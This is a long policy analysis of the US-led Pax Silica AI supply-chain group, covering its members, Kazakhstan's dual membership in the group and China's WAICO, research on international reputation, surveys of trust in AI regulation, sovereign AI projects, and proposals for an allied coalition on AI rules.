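In the last full week of June 2026, while foreign customers still had no access to Anthropic's best models, ten countries and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. The group has no common rules on AI safety, and the US government opposes binding ones. Even so, ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, up from seven the previous December. If the lack of American AI rules were driving allies away, few should have wanted to join.

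### What members sign and receive

Governments join by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a short, non-binding text. Signatories "encourage" partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. They say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping and overcapacity, and help one another enforce their own policies on sensitive technology. They also "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full stack. China is the obvious target, but the text does not name it. The declaration does not stop signatories from joining other groups, and it sets no standard for the "trustworthy systems" it mentions.

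Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, found "few tangible outcomes" by August 2026, although he supports the group and thinks it is the best available way to advance American technology policy. He listed a training programme with Stanford University, a pilot project to modernise customs and shipping in Panama, a planned industrial park in the Philippines, and an investment fund meant to combine money from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. He urged the administration to announce firm deals by the group's first anniversary in December.

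The Philippine project has already caused friction. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the agency developing the site, said Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, denied that the United States had sought immunity.

### Who belongs

The table sorts the members by their relationship with the United States. The count of 25 signatories includes the United States but apparently leaves out the EU.

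| Relationship with the United States | Signatories |
|---|---|
| NATO ally | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Ally under another defence treaty in Asia or the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Philippines, South Korea |
| Ally under the Rio Treaty only | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay |
| Partner without a defence treaty | India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
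| Not a state | European Union |

Eighteen of the 24 partner countries are treaty allies, while Brazil is the only clear treaty ally in WAICO, China's rival organisation. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed. Lithuania, which had objected to its place in the 2025 chip tiers, said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

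Only eight of the United States' 31 NATO allies have signed the Pax Silica Declaration in their own names, while 25 signed the Paris statement and 24 endorsed the one from A Coruña, both of which Washington refused to sign. The comparison is rough, because those texts were open to almost anyone and Pax Silica is more selective. France, Poland, Canada and Denmark have not signed Pax Silica. Trump has talked of acquiring territory from Canada and Denmark, which is a more obvious reason for them to stay out than American AI policy, though Canada did attend the launch as a guest.

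Several members joined despite recent quarrels with Washington. India signed in February 2026, when the two governments were repairing relations "after a turbulent year", as Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) put it. Sweden, Finland and Norway signed between March and May, soon after the dispute over Greenland. Italy followed on 31 July, a month after the Anthropic order ended. The Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026) said the country's decision confirmed "the central importance of the transatlantic partnership".

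The EU's signature is harder to interpret, because the EU and the United States signed the same text for nearly opposite reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented such international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty". In the same week, Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Member states' ambassadors had authorised the signature in early June without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment, a process that Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticised. So the decision to sign was probably made before the Anthropic order, and the order did not make the Commission reconsider.

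Italy also wants both American supplies and European capacity. Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica declaration* reports that Italy described its membership as complementary to the EU's and is bidding to host one of the large AI computing centres that Brussels plans to support. A country can therefore join Pax Silica while trying to depend less on the United States.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

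The governments of 35 countries and regions signed a separate text at the group's second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The text is formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, but American officials call it the AI Opportunity Statement. Some signatories belong to Pax Silica, while others have only said they want to align their AI cooperation with Washington.

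This text does take a position on regulation. Signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment", and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also hope to work together on research, energy and data centres, and to explore exporting their AI stack jointly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is what the administration wanted. The actual wording is looser, so a government with strict AI rules could sign it and argue that its rules encourage innovation by making people trust the products.

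Pax Silica members have not had to repeal any laws either. The EU still has its AI Act, and Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. In February, Helberg said that the group would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Four months later, the group admitted the EU, whose rules American officials most often describe that way.

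Both texts count against the claim that deregulation loses the United States allies. In the earlier model of two countries deciding whether to keep their rules, *p* was what a country loses when partners pull back because it dropped its rules. If *p* were large, it is hard to see why so many governments would sign. But signing required almost nothing of them, and the signatures can't show how many more governments would have signed, or how much more they would have offered, if the United States had regulated its companies.

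### Selling and subsidising American AI

Purchases of American technology would be better evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as the front end of a larger effort to promote the American technology stack. That effort also includes the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Companies put together full-stack packages, and the government selects some to support with financing and diplomacy. Helberg has called the program "the United States' signature AI diplomacy initiative".

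The administration does not seem to have published sales figures for the programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has won customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. Some former officials thought the Anthropic order had set it back. Daniel Remler, who advised the State Department on technology, told a panel in June that the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected other countries to prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". But Omran Sharaf, an Emirati minister, told Axios that it was too early to say what the order would mean, and that deploying American technology around the world was in America's own interest.

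In May 2026 Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, drafted a bill to create a State Department office that would make American technology cheaper and easier for allied governments to buy, partly by subsidising their purchases. It would cover AI models, chips, cloud computing, telecoms equipment and other products, with a fund of $500 million, according to Alper, in *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*. The bill does not appear to have come to a vote.

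Its sponsors believe that foreign governments buy from China "due to their low-cost". That explanation does not involve a lack of AI rules, and it differs from the view of the five Democratic senators who blamed inconsistent American policy in August. If price is the problem, the proposed $500 million fund is modest. China spent a record $213 billion in 2025 on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. Most of that spending has little to do with AI, but the fund would also cover only 5 per cent of the planned cost of a single American-backed data centre project in Kazakhstan.

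### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters revealed a draft letter from the State Department to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside" membership in rival groups with different expectations of their members. The letter did not mention China or WAICO by name, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

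The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording might change. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reported that a week later the department had still not publicly adopted the draft's position. No public evidence shows that it had sent or revised the letter by early December. It may have delivered the message privately or dropped the idea after the leak.

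There are therefore no known replies to the letter itself. The closest is an answer that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, gave in parliament on 9 September, published by her ministry (MDDI, 2026). Teo said that Singapore, one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, had also been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China. She politely declined to treat the two groups as alternatives, saying that such initiatives have different purposes and that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between them.

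Academics in Singapore saw advantages in joining both. *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thought WAICO membership could give the country more influence over AI standards, if WAICO proved independent and did real work. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought it could reduce Singapore's dependence on the United States and its partners. Analysts also warned that Washington might retaliate with technology sanctions.

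The officials who drafted the letter had a reasonable concern. Members of Pax Silica are supposed to coordinate on investment security and sensitive technology, and a government that shares information about these with Washington while working closely with Beijing could leak it. But the declaration that governments signed does not contain the condition described in the letter, and Washington considered telling them afterwards that they had accepted it. Sending the letter would be unilateral action, and it would have the same effect on US credibility whether or not the United States regulated its AI companies.

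### Kazakhstan's choice

Kazakhstan prompted the letter by signing the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Its president, Tokayev, sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference in Shanghai and told delegates that "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". In late October Kazakhstan was still the only country known to belong to both groups, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported.

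Kazakhstan's reasons have little to do with American regulation. About half of its export revenue comes from oil, and the government hopes AI will make the economy more efficient and become an export industry itself. Kazakhstan cannot make the technology, so it buys from several suppliers. It borders both Russia and China, and its "multi-vector" foreign policy of seeking useful relations with every major power, instead of siding with one, long predates both AI groups.

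Washington could withhold a great deal from Kazakhstan. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. A larger, $10 billion complex is planned at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, with Nvidia and the American company Firebird as partners. The Kazakh AI minister says it will run 100,000 advanced chips. That is twice the ordinary country cap in the abandoned 2025 chip rule, which was measured in slower H100 chips. Google has also agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana, the capital.

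Kazakhstan also uses American technology that Washington cannot withdraw. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on open weights from Meta, which the country has already downloaded. China supplies parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure as well, though China would struggle to replace 100,000 Nvidia chips.

Kazakhstan also has exports it could withhold. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and was second only to Canada as a supplier to American civilian reactors, providing 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to them, according to The Times of Central Asia. It also produces metals used in electronics and plans to produce gallium, which matters because China has restricted mineral exports to put pressure on Washington. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would not stop these sales, but it would make little sense because the group wanted Kazakhstan for its minerals.

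So far Kazakhstan has kept both memberships, and it has offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana. In mid-September, Washington was still signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay on both sides, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. But on 2 October Firebird's local company and two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, and the AI minister plans to have 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. Washington has not publicly punished Kazakhstan for hedging, but the real test will come when the project needs export licences for its chips.

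### Why middle powers stay between the two

Kazakhstan's behaviour looks like ordinary bargaining, in which a buyer with two suppliers gets better terms than a buyer with one. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more specific theory about "technological swing states", her term for middle powers with enough technical capacity to be useful to both sides and enough freedom to work with either. Her examples are South Korea, Singapore and India.

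The theory starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain how advanced AI systems reach their results, even with access to their inner workings. Governments therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which gives authority to whoever runs them. The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's systems or promises. A third country that both trust could do some of the checking, or help make their rules compatible, and so gain influence over those rules.

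Tran describes three strategies for such countries:

- **Delay and hedging:** they put off commitments while they cannot tell which technology or set of rules will prevail, because an early choice may be expensive to reverse.
- **Selective alignment:** they side with one power on some subjects and keep working with the other elsewhere.
- **Normative intermediation:** they use trusted institutions to bring different countries' standards closer together.

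Singapore's answer on WAICO is a clear case of delay. All three of Tran's examples have also aligned selectively, by signing the Pax Silica Declaration while still trading heavily with China. The third strategy is harder to find in these events, because neither Washington nor Beijing has asked a middle power to certify the other's models. The theory fits Kazakhstan less well, because Kazakhstan's bargaining power comes from what it can sell. It has minerals, electricity and a useful location, but it depends on others for the core technology and has no established role in testing AI.

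If Tran is right, these countries would give up the position that makes them useful by agreeing to exclusivity. They would want more in return than a country like Lithuania, which relies on American protection and was never likely to join a Chinese group.

### What exclusivity would cost

A government will choose Pax Silica over WAICO only if it expects to gain more from it. Most members have good reason to choose it because they share an interest in supply. Japan, South Korea and the European members need minerals and chips from countries that will not cut them off in a dispute with China, and American AI rules would not provide either. When Reuters revealed the letter, only Kazakhstan belonged to both groups, so a demand to choose would have immediately lost Pax Silica one member at most. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models, which would make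 WAICO less attractive.

The greater risk is to the group's growth. A country that might want to join WAICO later would have a new reason to stay out of Pax Silica, and nobody could count its absence as a loss. American plans also depend on some WAICO members. The second phase of the Panama shipping project, for instance, would include Indonesia, which has signed the WAICO agreement. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports that the China analyst Rui Ma argued the letter could do more harm than good, because it would let China present itself as the side offering open technology while Washington threatened to restrict access.

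The threat is also weaker than it sounds, since a member would lose little by being excluded from a group with few finished projects. Countries like Kazakhstan most want American chips, which the Commerce Department controls through export licences regardless of who belongs to Pax Silica. Washington could enforce its demand by refusing licences to countries that join both groups. That would restrict what partners may buy, as the chip tiers and the Anthropic order did, and those measures upset allies more than Washington's refusal to regulate AI did.

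Membership has not guaranteed access to chips either. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but is one of the five countries whose chip purchases the Commerce Department restricted in November 2026.

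## What reputation research, opinion surveys and adoption data show

It is hard to tell from these disputes whether countries generally lose allies by acting alone or by refusing to make rules, because several things happened at once in each. Larger samples can help. Political scientists have tested whether governments judge a state by its past conduct, and whether they cooperate less with a country their voters dislike. Surveys also measure whom people trust to regulate AI, and adoption data show which models people and governments use.

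### Do governments judge a state by its past?

During the Cold War, the American strategist Thomas Schelling argued that if a state backs down in one place, its rivals will expect it to back down elsewhere. Most scholars accepted this argument because it was logical, even though there wasn't much evidence for it. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press later challenged it.

Mercer drew on psychology to argue that leaders explain an opponent's retreat by the circumstances of that crisis rather than by the opponent's character, so they do not expect it to back down next time. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and American–Soviet relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials used an opponent's record of retreats to predict what it would do. They looked at its power and at what it had at stake.

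If Press is right, a foreign buyer of American AI should care less about the June 2026 cut-off than about whether Washington now has an interest in supplying it. Mercer's theory is less reassuring for Washington. He thinks leaders blame an opponent's character for behaviour they dislike, so an ally that lost a model overnight might likewise blame the character of the United States.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that Mercer and Press had looked for reputation at the wrong time. Past conduct, they argued, shapes what others believe about a state's interests before a crisis begins, and leaders mostly discuss new information once one is under way. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight over a colony. A historian who read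 only what Argentine officials said after the invasion would not find that reasoning.

To test their view, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded without using force, and a good one if it had recently fought and won. They assumed either reputation fades over ten years, and controlled for military power, distance, alliances, democracy and how often the country got into disputes.

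| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Country yielded last year, against one that has not yielded in ten years | more than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it yielded to | about 60 per cent more likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent more likely |
| Country yielded over territory last year; new challenge over territory | more than 15 times as likely |
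| Country yielded over something else; new challenge over territory | much smaller, and not statistically significant |

A change of leader made no clear difference, so a new government inherited the old one's reputation.

These are correlations, and countries that yield may have weaknesses that the controls miss. The result held in comparisons of each pair of countries only with itself over time. But military disputes are rare, so a doubled risk is usually still small.

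The disagreement has since narrowed. One sceptic, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, accepted that America's record probably influences its adversaries, and denied only that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. A later review of new books, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and more attention to when it matters most.

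### From military crises to AI models

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured a reputation for resolve, which is others' belief that a state will risk war. A ministry that buys American AI cares more about whether the supply will continue, and the closest evidence on that is about alliances. In a War on the Rocks article, they cited research showing that states that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than states that break them. They also cited evidence that reputation matters in government borrowing and economic sanctions. Reputations therefore seem to form outside military crises too, although none of these studies is about technology exports.

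If the finding about territory applies here, a broken promise does the most harm to confidence in promises of the same kind. The June order would then have made foreign governments doubt the supply of American models, and perhaps chips, much more than it made them doubt NATO. If the finding about leaders also applies, the next president won't restore confidence just by taking office.

But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo deliberately counted only episodes with a clear meaning, and the June order was ambiguous. A foreign government could have seen it as a response to a real security flaw, as part of a feud with one company, or as a sign that Washington will cut off anyone when convenient.

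Reputation research offers less support for the claim about deregulation, because a government that declines to regulate its own companies breaks no promise to an ally. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as their foreign policy does, but their theory is about how others expect a leader to behave in an international crisis. Light rules for AI companies don't reveal much about that, though the abrupt change from opposing AI rules to shutting down two models probably revealed more.

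### Foreign opinion and support for American policy

Allies could also pull back because their voters dislike the United States. Nye's theory of soft power implies that governments cooperate more readily with a country their citizens find attractive, but Nye did not specify when attraction leads to cooperation. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) tested that implication using things the United States wanted from other governments in 2003.

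They studied 58 countries, using surveys from June 2002 to May 2003 that asked people whether American foreign policy had a positive or negative effect on their own country. They subtracted the percentage who said negative from the percentage who said positive. They then looked at whether each government sent troops to Iraq, exempted Americans from the International Criminal Court, and voted with the United States on important UN resolutions.

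| What Washington wanted | 29 countries with the least favourable publics | 29 countries with the most favourable publics | Estimated effect of better opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops for Iraq | 21% sent them | 55% sent them | from 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Exemption from the court | 10% agreed | 31% agreed | from 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Support in UN votes | 52% of votes | 51% of votes | from 47.5% to 55.8% |

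The last column shows what the model predicts when opinion rises from one standard deviation below the average to one above, with trade, aid, alliances and other factors held constant. The estimate for troops is large but fragile, because the model has eleven control variables and only 58 countries, so the simple comparison of 21 and 55 per cent is a safer guide. An earlier study by Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein found that anti-American views had no effect on a range of diplomatic issues.

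Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute the difference between the three rows to how much the public cared about each issue. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly. Public opinion can constrain a government, as it did in Turkey. Turkey's leaders wanted to let American forces invade Iraq from its soil, and Washington had promised $26 billion. But 66 per cent of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and parliament refused. In Bulgaria, where only 28 per cent thought so, parliament approved taking part without a vote against.

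Most American requests on AI resemble the UN votes. Few voters know whether their government signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so a government can sign it even if its public dislikes Washington. Public opinion would matter more if people objected to an American data centre in their region or an American model in their hospitals. AI in general has become a prominent issue, but people who worry about it are not necessarily angry at American AI policy. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in a June 2026 poll of 15 countries, slightly more than one person in three named the development of AI as a leading worry for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security.

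Opinion can also improve. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Kelly Matush later studied public diplomacy and found that its effect on approval in the host country did not depend on the balance of military power, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2021).

### Whom allied publics trust to regulate AI

The best survey on AI itself comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and April 2025, it asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *How People Around the World View AI* that a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The table shows only US treaty allies.

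| Ally | Trust the US | Trust the EU | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NATO** | | | |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Greece | 37% | 38% | 34% |
| Poland | 37% | 44% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 56% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 35% | 68% | 25% |
| Spain | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Canada | 33% | 57% | 17% |
| Germany | 33% | 71% | 23% |
| Italy | 32% | 42% | 33% |
| Sweden | 25% | 54% | 15% |
| Turkey | 23% | 36% | 32% |
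| France | 21% | 47% | 17% |
| **Asia and the Pacific** | | | |
| South Korea | 58% | 53% | 21% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 7% |
| Australia | 30% | 59% | 15% |
| **Rio Treaty only** | | | |
| Argentina | 35% | 31% | 39% |
| Brazil | 35% | 26% | 32% |

Among the 15 allies in NATO, Asia and the Pacific, the median share of people who trust the United States on AI is 34 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the EU and 23 per cent for China. In the seven countries without an American defence treaty (India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa), the median for the United States is 62 per cent. Trust in the United States on AI is therefore lower among its allies, which fits the critics' argument.

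The survey gives less support to the idea that more rules would solve this problem. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, but very few people in allied countries trusted it to regulate AI. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own government to do so.

People's trust in the United States to regulate AI depends heavily on what they think of the country overall. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who disliked it. In Australia, the figure was 53 per cent on the political right and 15 per cent on the left. Both groups of Australians were judging the same American AI policy, so that policy can't explain the gap, and the survey may partly measure what people thought of Trump.

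The survey also cannot show whether trust was falling, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. It did, however, begin before Trump took office and end after the Paris summit.

Pew surveyed people on the subject again in 2026, this time more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that people in many of these countries trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI responsibly, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories. None of those five has a defence treaty with the United States. Comparing the overall result with that of 2025 is risky because the 2026 survey covered more countries.

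### General opinion of the United States

Opinion of the United States was falling for reasons that had little to do with AI. According to Cyprus Mail's *Only 11% of Europeans view US as ally, survey shows* (2026), the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that 22 per cent of Europeans saw the United States as an ally in November 2024, 16 per cent about a year later and 11 per cent in June 2026. It published the last figure on 10 June, two days before the Anthropic order, so the share had already halved before the order. In July, ABC News' *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump* (2026) reported that world opinion had shifted in favour of China after years of favouring the United States.

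Europeans are losing trust in the United States but are not turning to China. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) finds that nearly three in four now want the EU to "go its own way". In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Trust in the U.S. Falls as Skepticism Toward China Persists*, only 9 per cent see China as the EU's most important ally, a share that has not changed, and 57 per cent still support working with the United States on China, down from 64 per cent six months earlier.

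The answers also depend on what pollsters ask about, since someone can distrust Washington as a regulator, worry about their data and still think that ChatGPT gives good answers. The consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI models rather than governments, and only 19 per cent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. In the 2025 Pew survey, by contrast, a median of 48 per cent did not trust the United States to regulate AI. TechCentral.ie reported that 84 per cent of Europeans polled by Cluster17 did not trust American technology companies with their personal data.

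Most of the people who told Public First that they distrusted American AI models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. People who distrust American AI may keep using it, so low trust in a survey doesn't necessarily mean lost customers.

### Governments that build their own AI

Government projects are better evidence than opinions because they cost money. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) wrote that about 46 countries were funding about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, and that distrust of American technology, companies and government was a leading factor behind such ambitions.

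The numbers probably come from an early version of the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026. Soon afterwards, Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions in the index. By August the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries, with data up to the end of June, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

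CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts government-backed projects that serve national strategic interests and put public money into domestic computing, models or data. The threshold is low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Two-fifths of the countries have only one project. Spending is much more concentrated than the projects are, with the UAE and Japan, both members of Pax Silica, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

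Few of these projects amount to a break with the United States. More than three-fifths have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all projects rely openly on American firms. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. As CNAS points out, a government that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies still depends on American chips.

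Distrust is also only one of several motives. CNAS lists security, economic growth, local languages and culture, and fear of dependence on the United States or China. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), based on a survey for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, reported that the main reasons for interest in sovereign AI were control of data (72 per cent) and national security (69 per cent). India has the most sovereign AI projects, 11, yet 64 per cent of Indians told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI, which suggests that distrust of Washington is not the main cause.

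The term "sovereignty" is also used loosely. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* notes that people apply it to everything from making chips to requiring companies to store data locally. A growing count of sovereignty projects may partly reflect governments using a fashionable word for projects they would have funded anyway.

### Who uses Chinese models

Figures for downloads of open-weight models look much worse for the United States. Most of these figures come from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive told CNBC in August 2026 that Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads, according to The Next Web. *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million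 for Meta's.

Download counts are a poor measure of use, though. One company's software may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a ministry may download it once and serve a whole country. The totals also don't show how many downloads came from allied countries. And they leave out closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they cover only the part of the market where American companies, which keep their best models closed, compete least.

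Governments that adapt an existing model still mostly choose an American one. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base, 14 use Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE use Qwen. The sixth, Kazakhstan, made its national model, AlemLLM, with help from the Chinese company 01.AI, though it also has models built on Meta's weights. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Singapore, the UAE and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica.

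Comparable figures for businesses are harder to find, because the companies that sell closed models rarely publish their sales by country.

Distrust of the United States does not explain the popularity of Chinese models very well, because more people distrust China. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 60 per cent did not trust China to regulate AI, 12 points higher than for the United States. In the Cluster17 poll, 93 per cent of Europeans did not trust Chinese companies with their data.

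Price and openness are better explanations. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China could offer models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at a much lower price. She compared this to how Huawei spread its telecoms equipment. An open-weight model also requires less trust, because users can run it on their own computers without sending data to China.

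Buyers may want open models partly because they fear an American cut-off, so distrust and openness overlap as explanations. But a buyer with only that fear could download Llama or Google's Gemma, which Washington can't switch off either. Buyers who choose Qwen instead probably see another advantage, such as better performance or a more suitable size, unless they expect Washington to block future American versions.

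### Whether anything changed after June 2026

If the Anthropic order drove partners away, their behaviour should have changed after 12 June. Hardly any of the available data covers that period.

| Measure | Reported by | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments to regulate AI | The News International | survey from February to June 2026 |
| Europeans who see the US as an ally | Cyprus Mail | published two days before the order |
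| Trust in countries' AI models | The Next Web | published in June, with interviews probably finished before the order |
| Sovereign AI projects | CNAS | up to the end of June, 18 days after the order |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Lazarus | six-month totals reported in August, with no monthly figures |

A global survey published in September found that trust in American leadership had fallen, but so had trust in Chinese leadership (Ruberry, 2026, *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership*).

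The growth in sovereign AI began before the order. Governments started 143 of the 184 projects before 2026, including 51 in the second half of 2025, the busiest six months. They started the other 41 in the first half of 2026. Kerry may be right that the cut-off strengthened these ambitions, but the project counts can't yet confirm it.

Two trends suggest that some governments want to rely less on foreign suppliers. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, and such projects made up about half of those started since January. The number of models that governments train from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024, to 21. CNAS attributes the increase to fear of losing access to foreign models. All 21 are far less capable than the best models. Both trends began before Washington cut anyone off from a model, so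 the order may have confirmed a fear these governments already had.

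## Proposals for a coalition on AI rules

A government that fears losing access to foreign AI can build its own or ask its supplier for firmer commitments. Most people who think American policy is costing the United States allies favour commitments, and they want Washington to make them within a group of countries that share some rules. Pax Silica formed without common AI rules, so a coalition on rules would have to offer members something more, such as guaranteed access, tests they all accept or limits on what rivals build.

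### What the heads of the AI companies asked for

On 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic, the G7 leaders met technology executives at a private lunch in Évian. At the lunch, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that members cooperate on trade in chips, on "structured access" to frontier models, and on countering the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Structured access generally means that approved users can work with a model under agreed conditions without receiving its weights. The coalition would exclude China.

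Public accounts of the lunch are based on unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing, and don't include details about what members would give up or who would check on them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a forum that sets "globally accepted standards for testing". Setting such standards would be difficult without the country that makes most of the leading open-weight models.

The companies had a commercial interest in these proposals. Anthropic had just lost every foreign customer for two models, and an agreement on access rules would make another such loss less likely. A common test would cost less than a separate one in each country. Standards that kept Chinese models out of allied markets would remove the companies' cheapest competitors. Their customers also want steady supply but have no interest in reducing competition.

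Canada's Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards. Three days earlier, he had said that Canada would be at fault if it did not diversify, so he seems to have wanted both American leadership and a way to manage without it.

### An allied stack instead of an American one

*US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), from a commission convened by the Atlantic Council, made more detailed recommendations the same month. It argues that a purely American package will not win over partners, who reasonably fear that Washington could switch it off. The commission proposes an "allied AI stack" that would combine American technology with what allies can add where the United States is weak, such as chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory and open-source models.

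Coalition members would write safety and security standards together and align their export controls. The United States and Britain would build on the network of safety institutes by sharing the results of their model evaluations with other members. All members would exchange warnings about AI risks in real time. They would also agree on encryption, access controls and audits, to give governments less reason to require that data stay within their borders. The United States would give "better assurances" that services would continue during geopolitical disputes.

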